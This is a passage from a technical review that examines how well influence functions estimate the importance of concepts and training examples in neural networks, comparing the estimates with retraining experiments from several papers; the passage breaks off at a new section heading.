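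Hu and colleagues attribute the plain version's poor result to the difficulty of inverting the Hessian accurately when the loss is not convex. That is plausible, but the EK-FAC edit might also have scored well because it changed the model less. To separate these explanations, one could check whether each edit moved the class scores towards those of the retrained model, which F1 does not measure.

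The averages may also hide differences between runs. On CelebA, the retrained F1 varied by about 0.035 from seed to seed, more than twenty times the average gap between editing and retraining. The average gap could be small because large errors in opposite directions cancel out, unless the edited and retrained scores also agree run by run.

### Removing the concepts ranked highest and lowest

The second experiment tests the concept scores more directly. Hu and colleagues ranked the CUB concepts with their influence function, removed one to ten concepts from either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and updated the model both by editing and by retraining. Removing the ten highest-ranked concepts lowered F1 by more than 0.025, while removing the lowest-ranked ones changed it by less than 0.005. The edited and retrained models' F1 scores always differed by less than 0.005.

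This is reasonable evidence that the ranking can separate a group of useful concepts from a group of dispensable ones, but weaker evidence about single concepts. An error of 0.005 would be a fifth of the effect of removing the top ten concepts and as large as the effect of removing the bottom ten. It would also be about twice the average effect per concept in the top ten, which is about 0.0025.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) gives the usual criterion for success, that removing what a method ranks highest should lower the retrained model's performance more than removing the same amount at random. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues include a random ranking in this experiment, but their main results allow a rough comparison. Retraining without ten random concepts gave an F1 of 0.7811, and retraining without the top ten gave about 0.755, so on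 these figures the ranking clearly beats chance.

However, the original model's F1 is uncertain. In another part of the main experiment, Hu and colleagues changed one concept label in 3% of the data and retrained, which gave an F1 of 0.7971 on CUB. This edit alters only about three in every 10,000 concept labels, so the result should be very close to the F1 of an unedited model. If the original model in the main experiment scored 0.797, removing ten random concepts lowered F1 by about 0.016, which makes the influence ranking's drop of 0.025 less impressive. If random removal instead barely lowers F1, removing any ten concepts might produce a loss below 0.005, as removing the bottom ten did.

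A ranking based on the label predictor's weights would have been another useful comparison. Because the label predictor is linear, one can rank concepts by multiplying the size of each concept's weights by how much the concept varies, which requires no Hessian and no retraining. If removing the top ten concepts in that ranking hurt performance just as much as removing the top ten by influence, the influence calculation would add little. Neither team reports this comparison in the main experiments or the appendices.

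Correlated concepts complicate any test of this kind. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to a regression on tabular data and found that removing the highest-ranked variables reduced accuracy about as much as removing lower-ranked ones. The rankings might have been wrong, or the remaining variables might have made up for the missing ones. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* deals with such redundancy by recalculating the importance scores after each round of removal and retraining. For CUB, this would mean removing "blue wings", retraining, and then checking whether "blue back" had become more important. Hu and colleagues seem to have ranked the concepts only once.

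The removal method can also distort the result. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) found that ROAR can leave behind pixels that count against the class but overlap the object, and these pixels reveal what the object was. When the test removed pixels with large scores of either sign, accuracy fell 6% below the level for random removal. Deleting a concept from a bottleneck model leaves no such outline in the image, but *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warns that the remaining concepts may partly encode the removed one. Its method, CBDebug, therefore measures how strongly the training images activate the unwanted concepts and uses those values to steer the retraining towards other concepts.

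### The ten most important concepts

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues removed each CUB concept on its own, retrained the model, and ranked the concepts by the resulting loss of performance. They then produced a second ranking using edits instead of retraining. The two rankings shared nine of their top ten concepts. Two random sets of ten from the 112 concepts would share fewer than one on average, so this is the strongest result in either paper for influence functions as a measure of concept importance.

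The overlap between the rankings is almost too good, given how noisy retraining is. Across the five seeds of the main experiment, the retrained F1 on CUB varied by about 0.005, although part of that variation came from the choice of concepts. If removing one concept typically changes F1 by 0.0025 or less, noise should substantially affect a ranking based on a single retraining run per concept. Hu and colleagues do not say how many runs they used for each concept, or whether the runs shared a random seed, which would reduce the noise. A second retrained ranking with new seeds would show how much overlap to expect between two rankings that are both correct apart from noise.

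The appendix illustrates the result with the top ten concepts for several species, and the list is the same for all of them. Orange upperparts come first even for the black-footed albatross, a dark brown bird. Only the concept values printed beside the names differ. The ranking is therefore for the whole model and doesn't show which concepts matter for recognising an albatross.

### Noisy concepts and repeated edits

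Hu and colleagues also tested removal on concepts they had deliberately corrupted. They flipped the labels of 10% of the CUB concepts in part of the training data, trained a model, and then removed those concepts. Retraining and editing both improved performance, by similar amounts. Because the researchers already knew which concepts to remove, the experiment tests the edit and not whether the scores can find bad concepts.

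Lin and colleagues then removed the corrupted concepts over ten rounds, 1% of all concepts at a time. Each edit started from the result of the one before, so errors could accumulate. For comparison, they retrained the model from scratch in each round. When they ran the same test with mislabelled photographs instead of concepts, the edited model's final accuracy was within 0.002 of the retrained model's. With concepts, they found a gap between the two models that stayed steady over the ten rounds. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of removing concepts.

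The constant gap is reassuring about repeated editing, at least for ten small edits. But if each edit added an error in the same direction, the gap should have grown. Perhaps the original training stopped early and the first edit made up most of the missing training, so later edits did not need to repeat it. This matters for importance scores because an error that is the same for every concept would leave their order intact but make a useless concept appear to matter. Lin and colleagues caution that large edits may still require occasional full retraining.

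### Mislabelled restaurant reviews

Sun and colleagues tested *CLIF* on language models. Their main dataset, CEBaB, contains restaurant reviews with ratings from one to five, and they trained on 1,755 of them. They used five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 3B, all released before 2025. They also ran experiments with the two largest models on 3,000 Yelp reviews, using 2,000 for training and 500 for testing.

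Sun and colleagues gave obviously wrong labels to 100 randomly chosen training reviews. On CEBaB, this lowered the accuracy of the predicted ratings by 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points, although their text gives a range of 1.9 to 2.5. RoBERTa fell the most, from 71.5% to 68.6%, while Llama 3.2 fell from 84.4% to 82.3%. When they set the weight of the 100 reviews to zero, every model returned to within 0.15 points of its original accuracy. On Yelp, both models lost 2.15 points and recovered almost completely. The Yelp accuracies must be averages of several runs, because one run on 500 reviews can only give a multiple of 0.2%, but they do not report how much the runs varied.

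Sun and colleagues conclude that influence functions can accurately identify misleading examples. Their experiment does not test this, because they had chosen the 100 mislabelled reviews themselves and already knew which weights to reset. A test of detection would rank all 1,755 reviews by influence and count how many of the mislabelled ones are among the 100 most harmful. Sun and colleagues do not report this count, which would be about six if the reviews were ranked at random.

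It is also unclear how the models recovered. The paper describes the procedure as free of retraining, but changing an example's weight in the training loss doesn't affect a finished model until its parameters are updated, and the paper doesn't describe that update. If it was an influence-function estimate, the recovery would be good evidence that the estimate works for a group of 100 examples. If the models were retrained without the bad labels, the recovery would be unsurprising.

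The researchers used Llama 3.2 to find the most harmful and the most helpful concept, and altered the data for each. They do not name either concept. After they disrupted the most harmful one, its influence score went from −5.67 to −3.21 on CEBaB and from −4.92 to −2.85 on Yelp. After they strengthened the most helpful one, its score rose from 4.87 to 6.02 on CEBaB and from 3.76 to 5.18 on Yelp. They interpret these changes as evidence that the scores accurately track the effects of concepts.

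However, Sun and colleagues compared influence scores only with other influence scores. They did not remove a concept and retrain the model, or report how the alterations changed accuracy. Because the formula uses the same inverse-Hessian factor for all the concepts in a review, the new scores may reflect only how well the model fitted the altered data.

For each of three test reviews, the most influential training review had the same topic and sentiment, such as complaints about noise and dim lighting. Three examples are too few to judge the method, and a simple search for similar text might have found the same reviews.

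### Rankings for a single photograph

An F1 score over a whole test set cannot confirm a ranking for one photograph. If the edited and retrained models each got 100 photographs right that the other got wrong, their F1 scores could be almost identical even though they disagreed on 200 photographs. Class scores can also change a great deal without changing any prediction. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* makes the same point about ROAR, which provides information about what matters to a model's accuracy, "not about which variables are important to any specific prediction".

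Hu and colleagues report scores for individual inputs, but these apparently measure the influence of single concept labels, not the effect of removing a concept from the whole dataset. On three knee X-rays, narrowing of the joint space ranks first, with scores of about 0.30 to 0.35. It is well ahead of the second concept on the two X-rays whose full lists are easiest to compare. The scores for birds are often nearly tied. On a photograph of a pine warbler, the first concept scores 0.03799 and the tenth 0.03776, a difference of 0.6%, so an approximation error of even 1% could reorder the entire list. Hu and colleagues do not report checking any of these rankings by retraining.

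Only one experiment in these papers examines individual photographs, and it concerns deleted training data. Hu and colleagues used a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's output whether a given photograph was in its training set. The average attack score was 0.0635 for 200 training photographs and 0.0495 for 200 unseen photographs. After an edit to remove the 200 training photographs, their average fell to 0.0521, about four fifths of the way to the average for unseen photographs. A similar test for concepts could train probes to detect the removed concept in the activations of the edited and retrained models, then compare the probes' accuracy.

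No published study appears to compare a per-input ranking of concepts with the results of retraining. The closest work, by Gao and colleagues, estimates the average importance of input features, not the importance of learned concepts for a single decision.

The missing experiment would test whether the influence estimates rank the concepts for each photograph more accurately than occlusion or the plain gradient does. It would need little beyond what Hu and colleagues have already done. To find their ten most important concepts, they retrained the CUB model without each concept in turn. Running those 112 models on the test photographs and recording the class scores would give a refitted score for every concept on every photograph, with no further training. Retraining five times per concept to average out the noise would take about 34 days on the single graphics card they used, or a few days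 on ten.

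## Experiments that remove training examples and retrain the network

Researchers have compared influence estimates with retraining far more often for training examples than for concepts. In a typical experiment, they remove one example, retrain the model, and check whether the loss on a test example changes as predicted. Estimates for concepts rely on the same kind of approximation, so they may also be unreliable in settings where it fails for single examples.

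### From linear models to small networks

Koh and Liang began with a logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tests a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. Training had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimated changes in test loss still had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes after retraining, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

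The design favoured agreement between the estimated and measured effects, because Koh and Liang continued training from the fitted parameters for 30,000 steps after each removal instead of starting afresh, and checked only images with a large estimated influence. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would still be 1 if every estimate were half the true value.

The logistic regression result gives some reason to trust influence functions for a linear label predictor, but neither result extends to Hu and colleagues' concept predictor, which has thousands of times more parameters than Koh and Liang's convolutional network.

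### The fragility debate

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far the early success extends. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained a network with one hidden layer of five units, using weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The influence estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists, and it is 1 when the order is the same.

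Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56, and an eight-layer network did considerably worse than a shallow one. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with a random approximation made only a small difference, so most of the error came from something else.

Basu and colleagues then tested larger image networks, all designed before 2016, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, retraining briefly from the fitted parameters after each removal. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

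| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The decline from small to large networks is clear, but the individual figures are uncertain because, with 40 images, chance alone produces a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction about one time in twenty. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, both VGG networks and ResNet18 did better without it on the test image with the highest loss. For ResNet18, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

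Accuracy also depended on which examples the researchers checked. In the small convolutional network, the estimates were good for the most influential training images but much worse for images at the 30th percentile of influence. The Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. If concepts behave similarly, the top few places in a concept ranking are more reliable than the middle, and a successful check on one test image doesn't validate the ranking for another.

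The results were worst on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. For two random test photographs, the estimates for the top 50 training images had correlations below 0.15 with the retraining results. The retraining results were also in doubt, because further training alone can hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes through the full dataset, the loss on one of the two test photographs fell by 0.68.

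In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the tests were at fault. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition.

However, they calculated influence for the last layer only, and on Iris they retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer is a linear classifier on fixed inputs, which suits influence functions no matter how many layers come before it. The result is encouraging for a linear label predictor but weak evidence about a network in which every layer can change.

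Epifano and colleagues confirmed the failure on larger networks. Only their smallest network, a fully connected one trained on MNIST, gave a significant correlation. They dispute what this means, partly because a Spearman correlation can be misleading. The correlation was about 0.85 both for an Iris network whose estimates followed the true effects except in scale and for an MNIST network whose estimates clearly did not follow them. On MNIST, the test loss also jumped around during retraining from the fitted parameters, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum.

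They also point out that one example has little weight in a large dataset. Removing a flower from Iris changes the training loss by 1/150, while removing a digit from MNIST changes it by 1/60,000. They conclude that nobody has shown the estimates to be wrong. That is fair, but an unreliable test also can't show that the estimates are right.

A concept accounts for a much larger share of the training loss than a single example does, so the effect of removing it should be easier to measure above the noise of retraining but harder to extrapolate.

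### Five sources of disagreement

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. To illustrate them, suppose a parameter $\theta$ is trained to estimate the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training moves $\theta$ up towards the mean of 4 but stops early, at 3. An analyst then estimates the effect of removing the example 10, using a damping of $\lambda = 0.25$.

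The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original starting point and continuing from the fitted parameters. The loss for a mean has only one minimum, so both methods give 2, the mean of the remaining numbers. A network's loss has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. Suppose two concepts always have equal values in the training data, and the loss is lowest when their weights add up to 1. Gradient descent ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$ if the weights start at $(0, 0)$, and at $(0.8, 0.2)$ if they start at $(0.6, 0)$. The two models agree on all the training data, but for a new photograph with concept values $(2, 0)$ their scores are 1 and 1.6.

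Damping causes the proximity gap because it penalises movement away from the fitted parameters. In the example, the penalty changes the result of retraining from 2 to 2.25.

The non-convergence gap arises when the original training stopped early. Retraining without 10 then combines the effect of the removal with the effect of finishing the training. Bae and colleagues isolate the effect of the removal by replacing the training labels with the model's own current predictions. The current parameters are optimal for these new labels, so any change in them must come from the removal. In the example, the result is 1.25.

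Linearisation error comes from following a straight line instead of the true path, and in this example it moves the result to 1.6. Solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian. It is zero here because the Hessian is a single number.

| Calculation | Value of $\theta$ without 10 |
|---|---|
| Retrain from the original starting point | 2 |
| Continue from 3 | 2 |
| Continue from 3, with the damping penalty | 2.25 |
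| The same, with current predictions as labels | 1.25 |
| Straight-line estimate of that result (the influence function) | 1.6 |

Starting from 3, the influence function predicts that removing 10 will lower $\theta$ by 1.4, while retraining lowers it by only 1. Both figures are below the effect on fully trained values, which is 2, because full training gives 4 with all four numbers and 2 without 10. Retraining from 3 understates the effect because it leaves out the rise from 3 to 4 that further training on all four numbers would have produced. Bae and colleagues therefore suggest that an influence estimate may be more useful than retraining when a network has not converged.

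They call the quantity that gives 1.25 in the example the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a network with parameters $\theta^s$, outputs $f(\theta, x)$ and removed example $z$, it is

$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the new output for example $i$ has moved from the current one. It is the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the current output, so it is zero when the output hasn't changed. For squared error it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The middle term removes $z$, and the last is the damping penalty. The PBRF therefore describes a network that loses one example while its parameters and its predictions on the training data stay close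 to what they were.

Bae and colleagues measured all five parts on tasks that included regression, image classification and language modelling. For each network, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and recorded how much the outputs on the training data changed at each step of the decomposition. In logistic regression, every part was small. In the neural networks, most of the disagreement came from the warm start, the damping and the early stopping. Linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. For a small language model trained for only ten passes through the data, early stopping contributed most.

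They also compared the estimated changes in test loss on MNIST with three versions of the truth. These are the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the fitted parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

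If these figures come from the same 20 removals, any correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 could be due to chance. Even so, the estimates had no detectable correlation with retraining from scratch in any of the five networks, and a fairly strong correlation with the PBRF in four. The exception was LeNet, but its Pearson correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, so the estimates probably captured a few large effects but not the order of the small ones.

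Network depth had no strong effect on any of the five parts, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, and weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the estimate more accurately approximated a quantity that was further from the result of retraining.

Later work has largely adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF to justify applying influence functions to networks that haven't converged. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence function for the PBRF. The formula replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. It gives the exact initial slope as an example's weight changes, but using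 it to estimate the effect of removing the example entirely still introduces a linearisation error. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as having more realistic assumptions.

Agreement with the PBRF rules out large numerical errors, but it doesn't show that the PBRF is the right quantity for every purpose. The PBRF can help find mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues point out, because that only requires unusual examples to stand out. It is less suited to estimating the refitted score for a concept, which compares the current network with one that never learned the concept. A network trained from the start without "striped" might learn different features for the other 111 concepts, and the PBRF doesn't capture this because it keeps predictions close to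 the current ones. A concept ranking from influence functions on a deep concept predictor is therefore better read as a ranking of local sensitivity, and it is worth checking whether the order stays the same when the damping changes.

### Removing many examples at once

A concept usually involves many training examples, so estimation errors that are negligible for one example can matter. In logistic regression, influence estimates usually preserve the order of the effects of removing groups but understate their size. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and photographs. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups contained examples that shared a feature value, some formed clusters, and others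 consisted of the most helpful or most harmful examples for one prediction.

The Spearman correlations between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, even though many estimates were far too small. The estimates did not reliably understate the effect for groups whose removal lowers the loss on a test example, probably because a loss cannot fall below zero however large the removed group is. Class scores have no such lower limit, so they are a simpler output to use for concepts.

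As with single examples, the estimates are usually too small because the old Hessian still includes the removed data. Koh, Ang and colleagues derive the size of the error for a group of $m$ identical examples in a two-class linear model. If each copy has leverage $h$, then

$$\text{Newton step} = \frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1 - mh}.$$

Fifty copies of an example with a leverage of 0.01 each have a combined leverage of 0.5, so the influence estimate is half the Newton step. If each copy has a leverage of 0.019, the combined leverage is 0.95 and the estimate is 5% of the Newton step. The combined leverage is high when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones.

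This can change the order of a concept ranking. Suppose removing one concept's examples would change a class score by 2, and those examples have a combined leverage of 0.5. The estimate is then 1. Another concept with a true effect of 1.3 and a combined leverage of 0.1 gets an estimate of 1.17 and ranks higher. The method therefore underrates concepts whose examples are unlike the rest of the dataset, such as stripes in a collection where only zebras have them. Koh, Ang and colleagues also constructed artificial data in which the estimates for some groups had the wrong sign. They could not fully explain why the estimates were so much better on real datasets.

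They also studied groups that arise naturally. In a language task with 392,702 training examples, they estimated the influence of each crowdworker's examples. The correlations between these estimates and the effects measured by retraining ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The most prolific worker had written 35,000 examples, which were estimated to make the model worse overall, and retraining without them confirmed this. The model was linear and was right only about half the time, so the result may not extend to better models, but it shows that the estimates can detect a harmful group that makes up 9% of the data.

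Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a correction for group size. Let $p$ be the share of the training data in group $U$, and $H_U$ the average Hessian of its members. Their estimate of the change in the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n(1-p)}\left[I - \frac{p}{1-p}\big(I - H^{-1}H_U\big)\right]H^{-1}\sum_{z\in U}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

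The factor $1/(1-p)$ accounts for each remaining example's larger weight after the removal. The bracket accounts for any difference between the group's curvature and the average curvature. These are the first two terms of the Newton step's series expansion in that difference.

In the example of the mean, all four numbers have the same curvature, so the bracket has no effect. The second-order estimate after removing 3 and 10 is then exactly right at 1.5, whereas the plain influence function gave 2.75. The correction is much less useful for an isolated example with high leverage. In the earlier regression with inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the plain estimate for removing the last point was 3% of the true change, and the second-order estimate is about 8%. Two terms of the series are not enough because that point's curvature differs too much from the average.

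Basu, You and Feizi tested the correction on MNIST with logistic regression. When they removed half the training data, the correction raised the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the retraining results by more than 55%. For groups of images from the same class, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. In a neural network with two hidden layers, both the plain and the corrected estimates were too small and had no significant correlation with the retraining results.

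That last result is the closest precedent for editing a concept predictor, and it is discouraging. The comparison isn't exact, because deleting a concept removes a small part of the training signal from every photograph instead of removing some photographs entirely.

Removing examples one at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If a dataset contains 50 nearly identical photographs of a striped fish, each has almost no leave-one-out effect because the other 49 remain. Removing all 50 might stop the network recognising the fish. Sindlinger and colleagues mention such missed group effects as one reason researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target, even when it is computed exactly.

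### When another random seed matters more than the removal

A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If changing the seed alters a prediction more than removing an example does, comparing one training run with the example to one without it cannot reveal the example's effect.

Some of this randomness affects influence estimates, because they depend on the parameters that a particular run produced. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. An image that had a high influence score when it came early in training had a much lower score when it came later.

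A distributional account compares the whole range of outcomes over many training runs that include an example with the range over many runs that leave it out, rather than predicting the outcome of a single run. Mlodozeniec and others developed such an account in 2025. Sindlinger and colleagues cite their work for the finding that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining.

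Panda and colleagues turn the comparison into a hypothesis test. Someone sees the result of a training run and has to guess whether a set of examples was in the training data. The easier the guess, the more influence the set has. If the test wrongly concludes "removed" with probability $\alpha$ and wrongly concludes "included" with probability $\beta$, the influence is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

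where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When both sets of outcomes are normal with the same spread, the size of $\mu$ is the difference between their averages divided by their standard deviation.

Two training examples can have the same average effect on accuracy but differ in important ways. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% with one whose removal raises it by 1% in a tenth of runs. The first matters more to someone who will train once, and the second to someone who will train many times and keep the best model. They argue that training by many small steps tends to produce normal distributions, for which the mean $\mu$ alone is enough to rank the examples.

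The same reasoning applies to concepts. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that removing "striped" lowers a zebra score by 0.2 on average, while the score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then $|\mu| = 0.5$, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the removal in only about 13% of single runs, so a concept ranking without error bars may largely reflect the seed. Measuring the drop with a standard error of 0.1 would take 32 runs with the concept and 32 without it, each with a separate seed. Doing this for all 112 CUB concepts would take about seven months on one graphics card at the speed Hu and colleagues report.

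Panda and colleagues avoid these repeated runs by estimating $\mu$ from one run. After each pass through the training data, their method, f-INE, records how similar the test example's gradient is to the average gradient of a random batch, once with the examples in question and once without them. It then measures how easily one can tell the two sets of records apart. Subtracting values from a second training run removes trends common to both runs.

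f-INE was tested mainly on finding bad data. On MNIST, with 20% of the images mislabelled, it found 3.8% more of the mislabelled images on average than influence functions did. In another test, biased instructions were added to the data for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the instructions biased against Joe Biden, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Over three seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64% less relative to their size.

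These results show that the scores are stable and useful for cleaning data, but they don't show that f-INE predicts the effect of retraining. The network always trains on the full dataset, and only the batches used for the gradient comparison leave out the examples in question. The method also reports the largest value of $\mu$ over all possible thresholds, which tends to exaggerate influence when there are few records. Applying f-INE to concepts would require comparing gradients with and without a concept's training errors, then checking the resulting ranking against real retraining.

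### Following the training run

Another group of methods drops the assumption that training reached a minimum and differentiates through the training steps themselves. Suppose each step of gradient descent moves the parameters by the step size $\eta$ times the gradient, and an example $z$ has a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. If $u_t$ is the derivative of the parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$ after $t$ steps, then

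$$u_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,u_t - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t), \qquad u_0 = 0.$$

The calculation evaluates the Hessian $H_t$ and the gradient at that step's parameters, so it accounts for early stopping and needs no inverse. If $H_t$ and the gradient stayed constant, all curvature were positive, and the steps were small enough, $u_t$ would approach the ordinary influence formula, $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$. Convergence is slow in nearly flat directions. With a curvature of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, 10,000 steps cover about 10% of the distance. Short training therefore limits movement in flat directions much as damping does, but the amount depends on the actual training run instead of a value the analyst chose.

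SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) saves computation by dividing the training run into segments and treating the curvature within each as constant. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the run exactly. Sindlinger et al. describe both as promising closer agreement with the leave-one-out effect than influence functions offer, but left them out of their experiments because they are hard to scale to many test cases.

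One backward pass through a training run measures how sensitive one class score on one photograph is to the weight of every concept. Each additional photograph requires another pass. Retraining without each of CUB's 112 concepts in turn takes 112 runs, but those runs cover every photograph, so backward passes can save time only when the analyst wants to explain a few decisions.

Even an exact derivative describes only the effect of a small change in a concept's weight. In the earlier example with stripes and hooves, extrapolating from a correct initial slope gave an importance of −7.5 instead of 0.2. Following the training run to convergence would give the same slope, and so the same wrong importance.

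## Experiments that trace concepts to the training examples behind them

Influence scores for training examples offer an indirect way to find the concepts behind a decision. An analyst ranks the training examples by their estimated effect on the decision and looks for what the top-ranked examples have in common. This requires no concept labels, and the estimates don't have to predict the result of retraining accurately as long as they place the most influential examples near the top.

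### From influential examples to a shared property

Koh and Liang used influence functions to compare two classifiers that tell dogs from fish, a partly frozen Inception v3 network and a support vector machine that classified images by how close their pixel values were to those of the training images. Both correctly labelled the same photograph of a fish, but for different reasons. In the support vector machine, training images with very different pixels from the photograph had almost no influence. Among those with similar pixels, fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly hurt it. In Inception, pixel distance mattered much less, and Koh and Liang took the two most helpful training images as a sign that the network had learned the distinctive features of clownfish.

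"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" inferred the concept "clownfish" from two pictures and did not test it by removing clownfish and retraining. Some of the most helpful images for Inception were dogs, which looked very different from the test fish even to the network. A training example can support a decision by showing the classifier what the other class looks like, so it may share no concept with the image it helps classify.

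Koh and Liang's hospital experiment is easier to check because they caused the model's errors deliberately. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these test children, each of the 4 training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction as the next most influential patient. Using the formula for altered training examples, they then found that the "child" feature accounted for much of that influence.

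The problem had not been obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than this feature. It might have ranked higher by its occlusion score for this child.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2022) introduces a similar two-step method for text classifiers, called training-feature attribution. It finds the influential training examples, then uses saliency maps to highlight the important features within them. The method may be harder to use on images. *Concept Influence* cites work on vision models by Bacha and George (2025), in which highly influential examples were often outliers rather than typical examples of a concept.

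Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, looked for shortcuts in text classification. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another, using 10,000 examples for each task. They first checked the influence scores. For each test input, they retrained the model without a tenth of the training data and measured how much its confidence in the original answer changed, averaged over five random seeds.

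| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, reviews | Change in confidence, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive tenth | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Most opposed tenth | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| Random tenth | −1.7% | +0.1% |

The scores clearly identified supportive examples. The evidence for opposed examples is weaker because the changes were not much larger than the variation between seeds.

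A known shortcut in the sentence task is to answer "follows" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. In one test pair, the first sentence was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the second was "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most supportive training examples included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself. The most opposed examples also reused many words, but their second sentences did not follow from the first. This suggests that the model relied on word overlap. A saliency map can't show this directly, because it scores one word at a time and overlap is a relation between two sentences. Han and colleagues found that saliency maps and influence scores agreed on the reviews but not on the sentence pairs.

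It is hard to identify a concept from a list of influential examples because the examples share many properties. If the 50 most influential photographs for a zebra decision all show zebras, they share stripes, hooves and probably grass. To separate these properties, an analyst would have to compare the influence of photographs of other striped animals with that of photographs of plain ones. *Concept Influence* also warns that people who inspect top examples can miss patterns, disagree with one another or find what they expected.

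### Which examples taught the network a concept

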